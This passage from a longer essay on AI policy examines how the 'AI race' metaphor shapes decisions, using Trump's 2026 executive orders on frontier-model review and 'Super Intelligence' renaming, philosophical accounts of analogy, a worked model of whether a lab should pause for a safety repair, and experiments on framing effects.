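On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The order would have created a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

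Trump gave the race with China as his reason, saying that America was leading and he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks had phoned him that morning, reportedly to warn that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American companies down and hand China the lead. Another source gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

The race metaphor alone cannot explain why Trump refused to sign the order in May, even though this looks like the best example of the metaphor stopping a policy. He signed a version of the order twelve days later, on 2 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Executive Order* (2026) records. In that time, America's position relative to China had hardly changed, and neither had the way the administration talked about it. The signed text opens by stating that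 the United States continues to lead the world in AI, and the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), speaks of continuing to "dominate globally".

Pressure from political allies is a more likely reason the order was signed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent belonged to a White House group that wanted it signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other pro-Trump figures had just called for mandatory testing. The metaphor may still have influenced the order's contents. Comparing the May and June texts, with a record of who asked for each change, would show whether fear of losing the lead weakened the order.

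### A new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new name is a frame rather than a metaphor, since it does not describe AI as some other thing, but it is an unusually clear case of changing the wording without changing the law. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order defines the new term by referring to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it probably includes email spam filters.

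The motive seems to have been political. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico, which described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development. That fits the view that people choose words to suit their interests. Whether the new name changes anything is a separate question, and so far it has not fully replaced the old one. The State Department calls its Pax Silica agreement on AI supply chains an effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times on the same page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered the state's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

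The name, chosen to advertise the technology, may also make it sound dangerous, which its author didn't intend. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI that is still hypothetical, which Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban. Giella reports that in early December Trump praised the new term as more accurate, then added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. This one remark doesn't show that the word made him more cautious.

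The order could still change the law indirectly. It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If Congress copied the current definition of AI, only the name would change. If it defined the term as AI that outperforms people, later laws using the term would not cover most of the systems now in use.

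The order sets no date by which agencies must switch to the new name, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out, so some will switch sooner than others. A researcher could compare the rules and contracts that each agency issues before and after it switches. The comparison could mislead, because the agencies that switch first may be those most eager to please the White House, and they might have changed their decisions anyway.

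## How to test an argument that rests on a metaphor

Researchers may never find out how far the race metaphor influenced any particular government, but anyone can check whether an argument that uses it is a good one. Judges do something similar when they decide whether to extend a precedent. In 1932 the British House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. Courts later applied the same principle against engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but refused to apply it for a workman hurt by a defective crane. The decisions depended on whether the injured person could have examined the product first, not on how closely it resembled ginger beer. The drinker had no chance to examine the beer, whereas the workman had been able to examine the crane and even knew about its defects.

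### When a likeness supports a conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy. The source resembles the target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. Nobody has found a rule that separates good arguments of this form from bad ones.

Counting similarities is not enough to test an argument that rests on a metaphor. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to do so. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in Antarctica's frozen lakes, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica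 today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the comparison gives better support for life on Mars in that earlier period, even though the planet was less like Antarctica then.

Differences between the things a metaphor compares may be harmless too. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, whose parts need not resemble each other. The physical differences between AI companies and runners are therefore no objection to the race metaphor.

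The philosopher Mary Hesse set out a comparison in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Reading across shows which features the two share, and reading down shows how the features within each are connected. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already sorted the features into three kinds. The positive analogy is the known similarities, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the source that nobody has yet checked for in the target. The conclusion of an argument from analogy always comes from the neutral analogy, because the other two kinds are already known.

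Hesse required the inferred feature to have a causal connection with the shared ones, and ruled out any comparison in which the two things differ in an essential respect. But which respects are essential depends on what one wants to conclude. Paul Bartha's account avoids this problem by starting from the particular conclusion. It requires a clear connection in the source, which Bartha calls the prior association, between the shared features and the one we want to infer. It also requires reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to break it. In the ginger beer case, the connection depended on the customer's inability to inspect, and the comparison with the crane failed because the crane differed in that respect.

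An argument that passes both tests may still establish very little. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. The laboratory fluid was also attracted by points, so Franklin asked whether lightning was too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." Analogies are often most useful for finding ideas worth testing. People debating AI strategy tend to go from the analogy to a policy without testing the idea.

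### Testing "we cannot pause because we are in a race"

Bartha's account suggests a procedure that anyone can apply to an argument about AI:

1. Name the source.
2. Write out the entailment, and what makes it true in the source.
3. Restate it as a literal claim about the target.
4. Find which quantity it sets: L, r, the size of the risk or the list of options.
5. Look for evidence on that quantity.
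6. Repeat with a second metaphor that gives different advice.

The argument "we cannot pause because we are in a race" depends on the kind of race. A sprinter who stops will lose, but racing drivers stop for new tyres, and one who refuses to may lose to those who do. The speaker must therefore mean something like a sprint.

The metaphor implies that whoever stops will lose. In a sprint that is true because the other runners keep going, nobody can make up the lost time, and the first to reach the line takes the prize. Stopping also does no good, since the spectators are not in danger. The table compares these features with AI development, though only some of them matter to the conclusion.

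| Feature of a sprint | Does AI development share it? | Does the conclusion need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public ranking | Yes, roughly | No |
| The others keep going when one stops | Not known | Yes |
| Nobody can make up lost time | Not known | Yes |
| A finish line settles the result | None in sight, though some forecast one | Yes, if the loss is to be permanent |
| Stopping protects nobody | No | Yes |
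| Competitors can see each other | Partly | No, it counts against it |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the ranking, which is the similarity people cite most often. Of the features it does depend on, one is false and the rest are unsettled. The last row resembles the case of Mars. A lab could pause without losing much if it could see immediately when its rival resumed work, so the more AI development resembles a race in this respect, the easier it is to pause.

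A literal restatement of the claim has to say who "we" are. When an American official says it, "we" is probably the United States and the rival is China. When a chief executive says it, "we" may be one company, and other labs in its country would still be working if it paused. The restatement also has to replace "cannot", because any lab can stop training a model. For Lab A in the two-lab case, the literal claim is that if Lab A spends six months on the repair, its rival will probably release first, and the harm from that outweighs the good the repair would do.

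This claim sets three things at once. It puts r, the probability that the rival also waits, close to zero, and L, the cost of losing the lead, well above zero. It also reduces the options to stopping and going on. Since Lab A should wait when r is above L / (8 + L), we can turn the formula round and ask how large L must be for the sentence to be right. Waiting is the worse choice when

L > 8r / (1 − r)

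| Probability that the rival waits (r) | L above which Lab A should not wait |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 72 |

If r is zero, any L above zero is enough. A speaker who puts r at 0.5 has to believe that losing the lead would be at least 8% as bad as a catastrophe. At r = 0.9 the figure is 72%, and hardly anyone who says "we are in a race" has argued that losing the lead would be that bad.

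The test should also look for options that the metaphor leaves out. In the two-lab case, the rival is four months behind. Suppose that a three-month repair, less thorough than the full one, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 6%. Lab A could make it and still release first, with an expected loss of 6, whatever r and L are. With L at 8, the full repair is better only if r is above 0.75. This option is easy to miss if the race is pictured as a sprint, but less so if it is pictured as a car race, where drivers make pit stops.

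The evidence on r is poor. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a lab can stop alone, but it doesn't show whether its rivals would have joined it for six months. Lab A may also have several rivals. If three rivals would each wait with a probability of 0.8, and decide independently, the chance that all three wait is only 0.51. With four rivals it is 0.41, low enough that Lab A should release if L is 8. Real labs watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but having several rivals still favours the person who said we cannot pause.

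There is a little more evidence about L. DeepSeek's reasoning model came four months after OpenAI's and still made the company famous, which suggests that a few months' delay need not ruin a company. This is not evidence about military advantage, or about what would happen if AI systems began to do most AI research. Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect, such as data on how many business customers change supplier when a better model appears.

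People who collect evidence to test a metaphor should not look only for the kind the metaphor suggests. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought that atoms gave out light much as tuning forks give out sound, so they searched the spectra of the elements for the patterns that vibrating forks produce. Quantum theory later supplied the true explanation, which was entirely different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a worse possibility, that a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers keep producing data that fit it. A series of briefings on how many months China is behind would be data of this kind for the metaphor of an AI race.

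The second metaphor is "we must pause, because we are climbers on one rope". If one climber stops, the rope forces the other to stop too. Nothing connects the AI companies in this way, and OpenAI's pause did not halt anyone else. So the argument that r is close to 1 fails the same test as the argument that it is close to zero. The comparison is still useful because it shows the need to investigate what would make a rival stop. It also adds an option that the sprint metaphor left out, which is for two labs to bind themselves with an agreement that each can check.

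If one metaphor implies that r is 0 and the other implies that it is 1, settling on 0.5 would be a mistake, because this reveals nothing about the rival.

The sentence we began with may still be right. If good evidence put r at 0.2 and L at 8, waiting would lead to a loss of 14.8, compared with 10 for releasing, and Lab A should not spend six months on the repair. That conclusion would rest on the evidence about its rival, so the speaker could drop the word "race" without weakening the argument.

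### What weakens the effect of a frame

Few people will go through six steps every time they hear a metaphor, but hearing the other side can also reduce a frame's effect, and it is the best-studied remedy. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that most framing experiments showed each person a single frame, which is not how political argument usually works. One of their survey questions asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85% would allow it, and when it stressed public safety, 45% would. This 40-point gap is five times the gap in the cleanest of the crime experiments, perhaps because each version gave people a reason and not merely a word. But when people heard both considerations together, they tended to choose the side that matched the values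 they already held.

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested arguments about limiting urban growth and about an extremist rally. They varied how strong the arguments were, which side they supported and how often people met them. To measure strength, they first asked other people which arguments seemed persuasive. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not remove it. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. Repeating a weak argument did not make it effective, and when it met a strong one it sometimes pushed people further towards the strong one.

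For AI strategy, this means that a second metaphor will help only if the audience finds it about as persuasive as the race metaphor. Answering "race" with a weak comparison may do more harm than good. In these experiments, a "strong" frame is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is accurate, so a bad policy may win if its metaphor is more persuasive than the one for a good policy.

Discussion helps in some conditions. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, had people read an article about a proposed campaign finance reform. One version presented it as a matter of free speech, the other as a matter of special interests' power. Some participants then discussed it in small groups. The framing effect persisted in groups where everyone had read the same version, but disappeared in groups that included readers of both. The effect had also faded when the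 researchers asked again ten days later. Officials who hear the race metaphor every day don't get a similar break from it, and if their colleagues all use it too, their meetings resemble the groups in which discussion made no difference.

The evidence for asking people to explain their reasons is more mixed. *Exposition Effects on Decision Making* (Sieck and Yates, 1997) found that writing an explanation before choosing made people less susceptible to framing. But *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) found that people who enjoy thinking hard were swayed about as much as others when they saw only one version of a problem. They gave more consistent answers when they saw both versions, because they noticed that their answers ought to agree. This is a reason to keep the sixth step, since thinking for a long time within one metaphor may not change a person's view.

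This evidence bears only indirectly on AI strategy. The experiments on competition and discussion used arguments rather than metaphors, and those on giving reasons mostly used short problems like the one about a disease that will kill 600 people. Amsalem and Zoizner's review covered political issues in general. Nobody seems to have tested whether spelling out what a metaphor implies makes it less persuasive, although participants in the crime studies could easily guess which policy each metaphor suggested when they saw the two metaphors side by side.

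### Three objections

A literal restatement of a metaphor can also be a frame. In a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas observes that even a statute that defines AI without comparing it to anything may have framing effects. He holds that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. The two-lab case has a frame too, since it includes only one rival, one kind of disaster and a single scale for weighing a company's lead against everybody's safety.

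The test only needs a claim that people who prefer different metaphors could all see refuted, not a description without any frame. Examples are "the rival will release within six months" and "a lab that comes second loses most of its customers". Evidence will not settle every part of the dispute. Whether a loss to Lab A's shareholders should count at all is a question of values, which the test can at most make explicit. Frames also don't always impair clear thinking. Druckman reviewed the ways framing is supposed to make citizens incompetent and found some isolated cases, but concluded that people mostly use frames sensibly.

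The second objection is that saying "that's only a metaphor" is itself a debating trick. States and firms really do compete, and somebody who says "we are in a race" may just mean that a rival will release a dangerous system if we don't release ours. Pointing out that there is no literal race doesn't answer that claim. The objection is right. Neither the word "race" nor the absence of a literal one shows whether r is high or low, so a critic who wants Lab A to wait also needs evidence about the rival. The fair way to use the test is to ask the speaker for the literal claim and then argue about that. It is also wise to start with a metaphor one likes, and to be as ready to see the rope fail as the sprint.

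The last objection to stating the literal claim comes from people who fear a real disaster and have found that probabilities bore audiences. They argue that a vivid image may be the only way to make anyone act in time. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified crops had a large influence on early debates about nanotechnology, and the war metaphor made readers more willing to act on climate change. But anyone can use a vivid image, including those who describe AI development as a race. If a true danger justifies leaving out the literal claim, people who think the danger is China will leave it out too, and the side with the better slogan will win the debate.

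An image can draw attention to a danger without settling what to do about it. Oppenheimer took seriously the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Bethe then calculated that this was extremely unlikely.
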